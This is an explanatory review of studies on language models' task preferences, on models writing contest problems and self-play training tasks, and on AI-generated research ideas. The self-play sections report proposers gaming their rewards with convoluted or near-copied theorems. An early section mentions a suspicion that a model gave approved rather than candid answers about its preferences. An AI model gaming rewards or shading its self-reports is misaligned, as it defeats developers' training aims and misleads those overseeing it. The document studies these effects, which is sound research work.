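Anthropic tests its models' task preferences before release and reports the results in the system cards that accompany new models. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of part of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company compared pairs drawn from 3,600 artificial tasks. The best predictors of a model's preferences were how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks were judged to be. Mythos Preview's preferences correlated more highly with difficulty than those of any other model tested.

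The result is evidence that models don't simply pick the easiest tasks. It is limited evidence, because the highest correlation in a group can still be small, and judged difficulty doesn't measure how often models fail at a task.

*Claude Mythos Preview*, another page of the same summary, lists high-stakes ethical dilemmas and the creation of fictional worlds among the model's favourite tasks. Yet all 20 models in Wang and colleagues' study avoided Quora questions that called for ethical judgements. Mythos Preview was not one of them and may have different preferences. A high-stakes dilemma is also a very different task from a stranger's blunt question, even if both count as ethics.

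Preferences also differ between models from the same company. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5 prefers more creative and narrative tasks than Opus 4.8 does. The Mythos Preview card describes conversations in which two copies of a model could talk about anything. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Anthropic says it is unclear when such differences amount to more than "trained stylistic tendencies". Consciousness didn't become less interesting from one model to the next, so differences this large probably come from training.

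### Preferences in activations

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested whether a probe could predict a model's choices from its activations. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 122B choose between two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000, converted the choices into a score for each task, and fitted the probe to the scores. Its predictions for new tasks correlated with the models' scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. For topics left out of the fitting, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87, so the probe doesn't just recognise topics.

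Some of this accuracy must come from separating harmful tasks from harmless ones. Gemma's three least preferred tasks concerned bribery, false claims about herbal supplements and fake video testimonials. Predicting which of two harmless tasks a model will choose is harder, and more relevant to interestingness.

The researchers then steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the activations for the words of one task and subtracting it from the activations for the words of the other. The chance that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending on the strength and sign of the steering. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. The steering experiment on difficulty did not include this control. Gemma seems to use the information the probe detects, or something closely tied to it, when it chooses. The same method did not produce a similar effect in Qwen.

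The direction represents something broader than interest. The probe also separated true statements from false ones in both models, without further fitting. It may measure something like general approval, which a task can get by being safe, correct or useful.

Choices also depend heavily on the character the prompt asks the model to play. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma a paragraph describing a character, for example a mathematician with no patience for creative writing or a slacker who hates effort. The mathematician's favourites included a problem about colliding steel balls, and the slacker's included a true-or-false question about whether sharks are mammals. Across six such characters, the correlation between the character's preferences and Gemma's usual ones ranged from about −0.15 to 0.45. When the prompt told Gemma it was a helpful assistant, the correlation was 0.975, presumably because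 Gemma plays that character by default.

### Helpfulness, competence and imitation

Training to be helpful and harmless could directly explain many of these preferences. Developers intend for a model to avoid obscene or risky questions and prefer those it can help with most. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi suspects that Claude Opus 4.7 gave approved answers when Anthropic asked about its preferences. Binding choices reduce this problem only if training shaped what models say about tasks more than which tasks they pick.

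Wang and colleagues argue that helpfulness can't be the whole explanation, because users often want tedious work done and honest answers to uncomfortable questions. A model might also choose the task it can do best. It can explain a concept from memory, but a product recommendation requires current information, and relationship advice requires details that a one-line question leaves out. In GDPval, more capable models tended to prefer software developers' tasks more strongly. This fits the explanation, although their extensive training on code could produce the same result. When models forecast their own success, they often rank tasks in roughly the right order, which would be enough to guide such choices.

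The models may also be imitating people. Human writing is full of complaints about dull chores, so a model asked which task it would "prefer" might pick what a person would. Wang and colleagues call tedium aversion emergent because developers have no obvious reason to train it. But they had no access to base models, which are trained on text but not yet trained as assistants. Testing base models could show whether the preference comes from the text.

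Imitating human choices is a problem only if the aim is to discover the model's own taste. A model that imitates those choices well would be ideal for someone who wants a program to find problems that people will enjoy. The experiments can't show whether these models imitate people well, because Wang and colleagues did not offer the same choices to people.

### Choosing for interest

The choices show that many models have fairly consistent preferences between kinds of task, and that these preferences predict what a model will work on in a given setting. They don't show that models choose tasks out of interest. The leisure questions came from what models write unprompted, so even there a model could be choosing the text that is easiest for it to produce.

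To isolate the effect of interest on a model's choices, researchers could use pairs of harmless problems that the model solves equally often, with answers of similar length, one of which people find much more interesting. They would show each pair in both orders and with several wordings, such as "which would you prefer?" and "pick one to complete". If the model picked the more interesting problem well over half the time in all these conditions, helpfulness, competence and the order of the options would be poor explanations. People should make the same choices and, like the model, have to solve the problem they pick, because someone may rate a problem as fascinating but still choose to solve the duller one.

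## Setting problems compared with solving them

The models in those experiments chose between tasks that someone else had written. Writing a problem can be much easier than solving it, because the setter can start from the answer. For example, someone can multiply the primes 1,009 and 2,003 on paper in about a minute, but a friend given only the product, 2,021,027, may have to try well over a hundred divisions to find the two factors. A computer can multiply primes hundreds of digits long almost instantly, but there is no known way for an ordinary computer to factor the result in a reasonable time.

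A setter who works backwards from the answer can produce problems far beyond their own ability to solve. But nobody would put these problems in a contest, because they are much alike and there is nothing to discover in them. A good problem needs a definite answer, a difficulty that suits the people who will attempt it, no shortcut around the main idea, and an idea worth finding that earlier problems haven't used up. Smith's windmill problem has all of these except the right difficulty, which was not what was expected even though Smith had expert colleagues to try the problem on.

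Most tests of how well models solve problems don't measure how well they set them, because people chose the problems. When AI systems solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, for example, people had already found six problems worth setting. Models have since become better at solving problems, but a high score on problems that experts selected still doesn't show whether a model could have written them.

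### Writing problems for programming contests

In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had models write problems for programming contests, in which a contestant's program must give the right output for every test input within a time limit. The researchers interviewed eight expert problem setters, who all said they often start from an existing problem and change its conditions. AutoCode likewise gives a model a random Codeforces problem, excluding the hardest ones, and the model adds, removes or changes conditions to make a new problem.

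The model also writes two solutions, a fast one and a slow one that is simple enough to be almost certainly right. The system runs both on a large set of test inputs and keeps the problem only if their outputs agree wherever the slow one finishes in time. The inputs include every small case, extreme values and cases designed to make inefficient programs run out of time. A separate program rejects inputs that break the problem's rules. These tests are reliable, giving the same verdict as the official tests for 98.7% of the programs on 720 recent Codeforces problems.

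This check raised the share of problems with a correct fast solution from 86% to 94%. It appears to have discarded 27% of the problems. If so, out of every 100 problems, it discarded about 10 with a wrong solution and 17 with a correct one. That is wasteful, but a model can easily write more problems.

Top competitive programmers then graded the problems. They judged 61.6% good enough for training language models and 3.2% good enough for the leading student contests. One of the best uses a grid of 0s and 1s. A "portal" is a rectangle of a given size with 0s inside and 1s along its border, except at the four corners, which can be either. Contestants may pick one rectangle of that size and flip whole rows or columns within it, swapping 0s and 1s. They have to find the fewest flips that make a portal, or answer −1 if it can't be done.

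The solution relies on an invariant, as the windmill proof does. Flipping a row or column changes none or two of the cells in any 2 × 2 block of the rectangle, so it never changes whether the number of 1s in the block is odd or even. In a portal, every block that doesn't contain a corner has no 1s or two. A rectangle with an odd number of 1s in any of these blocks therefore can't become a portal.

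The problem is good, but its second worked example is wrong. It gives the answer as 5, but every rectangle of the required size in that grid contains an odd block that rules it out, so the answer should be −1. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that models struggle to write flawless examples. An experienced setter could fix this in a minute, and the graders presumably cared more about the idea.

### Problems that the model can't solve

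About 4.2% of the generated problems were solvable, but not by the model that wrote them. In one, two restaurant chains open branches at the junctions of a road network with no loops. Branches at neighbouring junctions must belong to the same chain, and branches two steps apart must belong to different chains. Contestants must place as many branches as possible, with at least one for each chain. The model had changed the rules of an existing problem, which made the old method unusable, and it didn't find a new method that worked. Its worked example is also wrong. It gives three branches as the maximum for a row of five junctions, but four fit if two of one chain are followed by an empty junction and then two of the other.

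The model set this problem without having the answer, unlike someone who multiplies two primes to set a factoring problem. A small change to the rules can make a problem much harder without the setter noticing. Problems that the model sets but fails to solve could be valuable for training, but AutoCode's check discards them because the model's fast solution is wrong. Zhou and colleagues say that finding such problems currently takes human experts a lot of work.

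Most of the problems combined techniques that contestants already know. They tended to test knowledge and careful programming more than a clever observation. On average, they were 334 rating points harder than their originals, so a contestant with an even chance of solving the original would solve the new problem about 13% of the time. The problems that experts judged novel were 498 points harder than their originals, compared with 108 points for the rest.

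### Experts and models disagree about quality

The models were poor judges of these problems. Ratings by OpenAI's o3 correlated at only 0.07 with the experts' ratings of quality and 0.11 with their ratings of novelty. Disagreement among the experts can't explain the result, because their quality ratings correlated with one another at 0.71. Agreement between o3 and GPT-4o was similar, at 0.72, so the models seem to share their errors, as they did on exam questions.

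The models did much worse here than when they rated how interesting online participants would find contest maths problems, perhaps because the experts knew enough earlier contests to recognise an old idea. Both o3 and GPT-4o are old by now, so newer models may do better.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using a model's prediction of a problem's difficulty instead, because it correlated with quality at about 0.18. That is better than 0.07, but it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in quality, too little to pick out good problems. The experts' own difficulty ratings correlated with their quality ratings at up to 0.60, partly because the grading instructions told them to mark down trivial problems and reserve the top grade for "appropriately challenging" ones.

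The gap between 0.18 and 0.60 suggests that the models can't judge difficulty well enough for this purpose. If the models' predictions are related to quality only through the real difficulty, the correlation between those predictions and the experts' difficulty ratings is about 0.3 (0.18 divided by 0.60). The average model's ratings of exam questions were about as accurate. When a computer can check the answers to a problem, counting how often a model solves it removes the need to predict its difficulty.

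### A reward for the right difficulty

Self-play training relies on such counts. A proposer sets tasks, a solver attempts them, and both learn from the results. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model plays both roles, and the tasks concern short programs. For most tasks, the proposer writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to predict the output or, given the output, find an input that produces it. The second kind can resemble the factoring problem. If the program multiplies two numbers, the proposer only has to pick them, while the solver has to work them out from their product. In a third kind, the solver has to work out the program.

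If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

reward = 1 − s otherwise

A task gets no reward if the solver always or never solves it. A task with a success rate of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.9, and one with a rate of 0.5 gets 0.5. The formula therefore favors harder tasks over moderate ones, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty the most.

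In practice, their description is closer to the truth than the formula suggests, because the solver makes only a few attempts. If a task is very hard, all of them will often fail, and the proposer then gets nothing. With n attempts at a task that the solver has a chance p of solving, the average reward is

average reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The second term is the chance that every attempt fails. The table shows the results for eight attempts, the number used in several later experiments.

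| True chance of success | Reward if s equals the true chance | Average reward with eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

With eight attempts, the proposer does best by setting tasks that the solver solves about 26% of the time. With more attempts, it would do best by setting harder tasks.

The reward depends on measured attempts at a task, not on the proposer's opinion of how hard it is. This protects training from the overconfidence that models show when they forecast their own success. It also limits what self-play can reveal about judgement, because a proposer could learn that longer programs tend to earn more without being able to tell which of two programs is harder.

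There is some evidence that proposers learn to set harder tasks. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) took 800 questions from different points in the training of a 7-billion-parameter model and had the trained model and the original model attempt each question eight times. The later questions were harder for both. Researchers could test whether the proposer had also learned to judge difficulty by asking it to predict the solver's success rate on each new task before the solver attempts it. None of the self-play studies described here reports such a test.

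Chae and colleagues also tried a reward that aims directly at a 50% success rate:

reward = 1 − 2 × |s − 0.5|

The modified reward is still zero when the solver always or never succeeds, but it is 1 at a success rate of 0.5 and only 0.2 at a rate of 0.1. The model's final accuracy was 2% lower with this reward than with the original. Such a small difference may be ordinary variation between training runs, and the experiment gives no reason to think the exact target matters much.

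It is also unclear how much the solver learns that is new. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when both had a few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the original models did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests self-play mainly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. Chae and colleagues tested only two small models, so larger ones may behave differently.

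### Problems without a definite answer

A proposer rewarded for difficulty can also earn that reward by setting bad problems. The simplest kind is a program that doesn't give the same output every time. For example, Python may print the items of a set in a different order on each run, so a solver can fail to predict the output even if it understands the program perfectly. Absolute Zero filters out invalid tasks before training on them. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without such a filter.

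The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of Python programs. A filter ran each program twice and accepted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. In some runs, the researchers rewarded the solver for correct answers, and in others for agreeing with its own other attempts. Under the second reward, it could earn a high reward by giving the same wrong answer 16 times. They repeated the experiment with a small artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one output. The table shows the accuracy after training.

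| Filter | Solver rewarded for | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Correct answers | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Correct answers | under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | under 1% | 18–38% |

The model learned with the filter even when its reward had nothing to do with correct answers, but every Python run without the filter ended far below where it had started. Pu and colleagues conclude that controlling which tasks enter training matters more for stability than improving the reward. This conclusion applies where tasks can be ambiguous. In the artificial language, a model rewarded for correct answers didn't collapse without the filter, because the language rules out ambiguous tasks, but it didn't clearly improve either.

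Surprisingly, when the solver was rewarded for agreement among its own attempts and there was no filter, training collapsed faster if the proposer's reward used the true outputs than if it used the proposer's own claims about them. The researchers think that a proposer with access to the true outputs writes cleaner tasks, on which the solver's attempts converge faster on one answer, right or wrong. A better reward signal for one role can therefore do harm if the other role's signal is bad.

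A filter that wrongly admits even a few programs does damage that is easy to miss from test results alone. When Pu and colleagues let in 5% of the programs that should have failed, accuracy on new Python tasks barely changed, but on the training tasks, the gap between the solver's agreement with itself and its real accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new tasks was still 65% when they let in 20% of the programs that should have failed, but only 0.4% when they let in 40%.

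Progress eventually stopped, even with a strict filter that rejected tasks with no definite answer. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were eligible for the training pool. The researchers attribute this to the proposer's limited ability to come up with new problems that suit the solver's level. Filtering doesn't produce better tasks to replace the ones it rejects.

### Hard problems that teach little

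A problem can have a definite answer and the right difficulty and still be useless. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, which ran self-play for much longer than earlier studies. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many of 3,323 theorems in Lean as possible. In each round, for each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one as a stepping stone. The solver attempted each theorem eight times.

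When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, its theorems became long and convoluted. Their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length, and more than 80% of the theorems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems. The proposer was succeeding by the measure that Absolute Zero's reward uses, since it produced far more theorems that the solver could prove and learn from than it did with a better reward. But the solver proved fewer of the target theorems than it did with the better reward.

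To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the guide, which is a copy of the same model that scores each proposed theorem. The guide rates three things. Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains assumptions it doesn't need and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the score is 0. Otherwise,

guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

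The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a version of the difficulty reward that also gives nothing for the easiest 30% of the theorems in a round. The score penalizes untidiness more than irrelevance. A directly useful theorem with one clear conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions gets 4 + 2 + 1, or 7. An equally useful one that ends in three unrelated alternatives gets 0, while a tidy theorem that has nothing to do with the target gets 1 + 2 + 1, or 4.

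The guide mostly checks whether a statement is tidy, though Bailey and colleagues describe it as judging elegance. A theorem can be tidy without containing a clever idea. The standard also came from the researchers, who ran a long test, looked at the theorems it produced, and told the guide to mark down the flaws they found. They had to train the guide on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini because the original model often gave its scores in the wrong format. A simple program that counted the alternatives in each conclusion might have prevented much of the collapse, but the paper doesn't compare the guide with one.

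The guide kept the theorems short and clear, but it didn't increase the number of proofs by much. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate that the system would eventually prove 67.1% of targets with the guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. The version with the guide was ahead throughout training, so some of its advantage is probably real.

Showing the proposer the unproved targets seems to have helped more than the guide did. Self-play with neither did no better than training the solver on the target theorems alone, while self-play with only the targets did substantially better. The researchers had supplied the list of targets, so the model didn't have to decide what was worth proving.

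Bailey and colleagues also point out that as the solver got closer to proving a target, it trained on more of the stepping stones written for that target. They take this as a sign that the stepping stones help. But the same pattern could appear if the solver was getting better at proving theorems in general, including ones that contributed nothing to the final proof.

Success rates in this system can also stop measuring difficulty if the solver's attempts at a theorem no longer vary. With one common training method, the attempts became nearly identical, so the solver tended to prove a theorem either every time or never. The proposer got no reward in either case and stopped learning.

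The trained model eventually proved more of the theorems than a version nearly 100 times its size. However, the smaller model had trained on the same theorems for about 200 rounds, while the larger one had four attempts at each. The result shows that self-play can make a small model very good at a fixed set of problems, but it doesn't show that the small model is better at mathematics in general.

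Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, also built an idea of a good problem into the reward. Their proposer writes optimisation problems, such as planning production with limited materials. Its reward is higher when the constraints share variables, so that the solver has to consider them together, and lower when it pads the problem with duplicates. The system keeps adjusting its target for this structure to match problems that are moderately difficult for the solver. Jiang and colleagues report that this worked better than a reward based on success rates.

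### Rewarding tasks for what they teach

A training task is meant to improve the solver, so it would make sense to reward the proposer for the improvement itself. A method called SOAR does this by training a copy of the solver on a group of new problems and measuring how much the copy improves on a set of reference problems. This takes a lot of compute, and every problem in the group gets the same reward, even if only a few of them helped.

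*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the improvement instead. Every task with a known solution has a gradient, which shows how to adjust the model's weights to make that solution more likely. If a new task and the reference problems call for similar adjustments, then training on the task should also help with the reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

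reward = cos(gradient of the new task, gradient of the reference problems)

It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. As in Absolute Zero, a task can earn this reward only if the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. Two equally difficult tasks can earn different rewards. But the method predicts the effect of one small training step, not what the solver will have learned by the end of training.

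The researchers tested it in Absolute Zero's setting with a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The reference was a fixed set of 32 maths problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. The table shows average accuracy late in training.

| Training | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Reward for the solver only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward for the proposer | 56.9% | 47.7% |
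| CompassPlay's reward for the proposer | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Most of Absolute Zero's improvement came without rewarding the proposer. Its difficulty reward added about two points on coding and nothing on maths. The figures for training only the solver come from a single run, so they are uncertain, but they suggest that teaching the proposer to aim at the right difficulty contributes much less than practising on tasks with checkable answers. The proposer wasn't quite fixed in that run, because it shares a model with the solver and its tasks could change as the solver learned.

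CompassPlay's lead over the difficulty reward is fairly clear on coding. On maths, its three runs varied so much that the 2.7-point lead could be due to chance. Its reward also takes longer to compute, and when both methods had used 69 hours of processor time, CompassPlay was ahead by only about one point on coding and 0.7 on maths. CompassPlay also had an advantage on the maths tests because, unlike Absolute Zero, it was guided by reference problems that people had chosen to represent what the researchers wanted the model to learn.

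The comparison with SOAR is less informative because the researchers had to rebuild SOAR from its description, changed several parts of it and ran it only once. Their version used more processor time than CompassPlay and left the model worse at both coding and maths than before training, but this doesn't show that rewarding measured improvement is a bad idea.

In Lean, where the researchers used no outside reference problems, the proposer exploited the new reward. It was given a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that theorem's proof also served as the reference. The easiest way to match the reference was to copy the theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed.

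To discourage copying, the researchers multiplied the reward by a novelty factor:

novelty = 1 − (share of symbols in common with the original theorem)

An exact copy now received no reward, and near-copies fell below 0.5% of proposals. Rewarding proposals only for being different from the original did worse than the ordinary difficulty reward.

With the novelty factor, the solver needed 40% less processor time to prove as many theorems as it did with the difficulty reward. New proofs come slowly late in training, so even a small lead in theorems proved can save many rounds. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 theorems with CompassPlay's reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. Each figure comes from one run, and the difference of 21 theorems could easily disappear in a second run.

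## Proposing research ideas compared with carrying them out

In self-play, a computer can check within seconds whether a task has an answer and how often the solver reaches it. A research idea can take months to carry out, so most studies have asked experts to rate ideas that nobody has tried.

### Ideas rated on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 NLP researchers to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting language models, on topics such as reducing bias or improving maths. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, using the same template. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and in a small test, experts could no longer tell the human proposals from the model's. Seventy-nine researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing their source.

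The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, and the experts' ideas averaged 4.84. This difference was significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The model's ideas also scored higher for excitement, at 5.19 against 4.55, but that difference was significant in only two of the three tests. The two sets of ideas did not differ significantly in feasibility, expected effectiveness or overall quality.

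The experts probably didn't submit their best ideas. Most of them (37) thought of one on the spot, and on average the experts placed their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on. The model wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, and a ranking program picked the best. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, so writing more would have added little. The study therefore compared experts' ordinary ideas with the model's top-ranked ones.

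The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves, the halves agreed only 56% of the time about which ideas belonged near the top and which near the bottom. Guessing would give 50%, and reviewers of finished conference papers agree 66% to 72% of the time. Averaging over dozens of ideas removes much of this noise, so the difference in novelty scores is probably real, though it doesn't show that the model's ideas were better.

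### The same ideas, carried out

To find out, Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study, 24 by the model and 19 by experts (*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 2025). Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea within it. They had three months, spent about 100 hours on average, and handed in code and a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Reviewers then scored the projects, again without knowing whose ideas they were.

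| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Extra fall for the model's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

Before anyone carried out the ideas, the model's scored significantly higher than the experts' on all four measures. Afterwards, the model's scores fell significantly more on all four. The experts' ideas then scored higher on every measure, but not significantly so when each idea counted as one data point. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately makes the experts' lead significant for everything except novelty, but that treats several reviews of one project as independent evidence. The study therefore gives good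 evidence that the model's ideas lost their advantage, but only weak evidence that they were worse than the experts'.

Luck could account for some of the fall, because unusually high scores tend to drop when someone rates the same thing again. The model's ideas in this study had scored higher on paper than its ideas in general, while the experts' ideas had mostly scored a little lower than experts' ideas in general. But even if luck produced all of that advantage, it would explain less than half of the extra fall in the model's scores on each measure.

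Unequal effort is another possible explanation, since the researchers spent 94 hours on a typical model idea and 113 on a typical expert one. However, the reviewers rated the two kinds of project about equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

### What the reviewers missed

Some of the model's proposals included work that was too expensive to do. One called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that no people had checked the results. Researchers dropped a human evaluation in this way from six of the model's ideas and none of the experts' ideas, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

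More generally, reviewers of the proposals tended to assume the method would work. In the first study, their overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but only weakly with feasibility (0.10). When reviewers could see experiments, they noticed weak results, missing comparisons with other methods and high computing costs.

Reviewers seem poor at predicting which proposals will turn out well, whoever wrote them. Scores before and after the projects were carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the model's proposals that were rated more exciting tended to receive lower excitement scores as finished projects. The average scores of the experts' ideas for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed, but an average can stay the same while individual scores rise and fall. The NLP specialists who guessed which of two methods would win did no better than the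 reviewers.

The way the model's ideas were chosen may have widened the gap. A program that picks the most promising of hundreds of proposals will favour those that look better than they are, and the experts' ideas went through no such selection. All the ideas were about prompting, which takes few resources to test, and Si and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to research that needs complex models or large-scale data collection. The model was released in mid-2024, so the results may not carry over to current models either.

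### Many ideas of the same kind

A model's proposals could each look reasonable and still be much alike. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares the range of human and model ideas, using 11,683 papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine models then each read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed an idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted all the ideas, including its own, by the research gap they address and the contribution they make, with seven categories for each.

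Only 12% of the human ideas set out to bridge separate methods or bodies of research, compared with 47% to 64% of each model's ideas. The main contribution was a synthesis of existing approaches in 5% of the human ideas and 23% to 39% of the models'. To measure the overall difference, Chen and colleagues used

distance = ½ × sum over the categories of |human share − model share|

This is the share of a model's ideas that would have to change category to match the mix of human ideas. When ideas were categorized by the gap they address, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human mix, at 0.35.

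The wording shows the same habit. When the researchers had a model summarise each idea in a sentence, "integrate" was the main verb for 34% of the ideas from two of the models and 2% of the human ones. People more often proposed replacing something, in 9% of their ideas compared with 1% of the models'. They tended to find one faulty part of an existing method and change it.

Ideas from this narrow range can still be specific. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly better than the human ones for identifying a precise bottleneck and avoiding boilerplate, although a model gave those scores. Neither reasoning nor more information brought the mix of ideas closer to the human one in the two models tested. With reasoning on, the share of bridging ideas rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving these models summaries of the full papers moved them slightly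 further from the human mix.

The set-up probably exaggerates the difference. The prompt gave the models a handful of papers and told them to look for gaps across the set, which invites a proposal to combine the papers. The human researchers may have started from a failed experiment or a bug, and only later worked out which papers to cite. Chen and colleagues report that other prompts gave similar results, but any prompt built around a set of papers has this problem. The human ideas had also survived experiments and peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts.

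### Proposals compared with the next year's papers

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025. They had agents (models that can work over several steps and take notes) search it for papers themselves and write proposals. They compared the proposals with papers that people published in those areas between January and August 2026. The experiments used six models and produced more than 90,000 proposals.

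To compare reading, the researchers used the Jaccard similarity:

similarity = sources cited by both / sources cited by either

If a proposal and a paper each cite 30 sources and share 10, they cite 50 distinct sources between them, so their similarity is 10/50, or 0.2. The score averages the similarity between each proposal and its closest paper and between each paper and its closest proposal. A batch of proposals gets a high score only if its proposals resemble human papers and together cover the range of those papers.

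To compare ideas, a model summarised each document in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model checked which parts of each human paper matched one of the proposals most similar to it. Rare matches count for more:

weight of a part = −log₂(share of human papers that match another human paper on it)

Among human-written papers on machine-learning systems, 43% match another on motivation but only 4% on approach. Rarer matches get more weight, so a shared approach (weight 4.6) counts nearly four times as much as a shared motivation (weight 1.2).

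The 2026 papers don't match one another very closely either, so Zhong and colleagues express the results as a share of the human level, the score the papers get when compared with each other. The agents averaged about 26% of the human level for citations and 18% for ideas. Each batch had only 300 proposals, while the human papers had thousands of others to match. But enlarging two models' batches to the size of the human set raised their scores only a little. The human level is still somewhat too high a standard, because people writing in mid-2026 could respond to work from earlier that year that the agents couldn't see.

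### Reading and proposing

Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents fall short more in what they propose than in what they read. When assigned a topic, four of the six models cited a wider variety of sources than the human papers did, up to about three times as wide, but this hardly helped them match human ideas.

One example concerns mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their parts, called experts, for each word. Loading an expert that isn't in fast memory causes a delay. A 2026 paper retrained the component that chooses the experts so that it favours recently used ones. One agent recognised the same problem but proposed leaving the model unchanged, guessing which experts it would need and loading them early. Another agent arrived at the paper's approach.

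In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents that could see one another's proposals covered nearly all the tasks and methods that people worked on. But they covered only about half of the combinations of task and method that people used, and matched few of people's complete ideas.

The agents worked in the same general areas as people but missed most of the specific problems people worked on. Among human papers on machine-learning systems, 28% share a specific problem with another human paper, but DeepSeek's proposals covered the problems of only 1% to 2%. The researchers are therefore only partly right that agents find the right directions but fail to turn them into concrete approaches, because these agents were missing the problems before they had to choose an approach.

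### Is resemblance the right standard?

A proposal that matches no human paper could be a bad idea or one that people have overlooked, so eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which. The table compares the reviewers' average ratings for each model with how well its agents matched human ideas. The figures for matching are averages over the four areas for agents that could see one another's proposals.

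| Source | Human ideas matched | Overall rating, out of 100 | Expected success, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 | 35.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 | 58.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 | 61.7 |
| 2026 papers | 12.3% | 49.5 | 70.7 |

Models that matched more human ideas generally got lower ratings. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, had the highest matching score and the lowest quality rating. Each model's rating depends on only 16 proposals, so the exact order is uncertain, but a higher matching score doesn't necessarily mean better ideas. A vague proposal might match more papers than a precise one.

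There is still a case for using human research as the standard, because the papers record choices that people backed with months of work, which is far more effort than giving a score. Zhong and colleagues also found that the unmatched proposals looked less likely to succeed, averaging 47 out of 100 compared with 54 for the matched ones. They take this as evidence that agents' unusual ideas are mostly weak rather than overlooked.

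However, the two groups' overall ratings were nearly the same, at 38 and 39. The reviewers also recognised 86% of the proposals as machine-written, which may have influenced their scores. They were again judging untried ideas, which the execution study suggests people do badly.

Resemblance is most useful for showing that a large batch of proposals has missed most of what a field found worth doing. It is a poor way to choose a single idea, because the best proposal might match nothing, and researchers who want a collaborator may prefer ideas they wouldn't have had. The citation-trained judge discussed earlier has a related weakness, because it learned what the community already rewards.

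### A model's preferences and a researcher's

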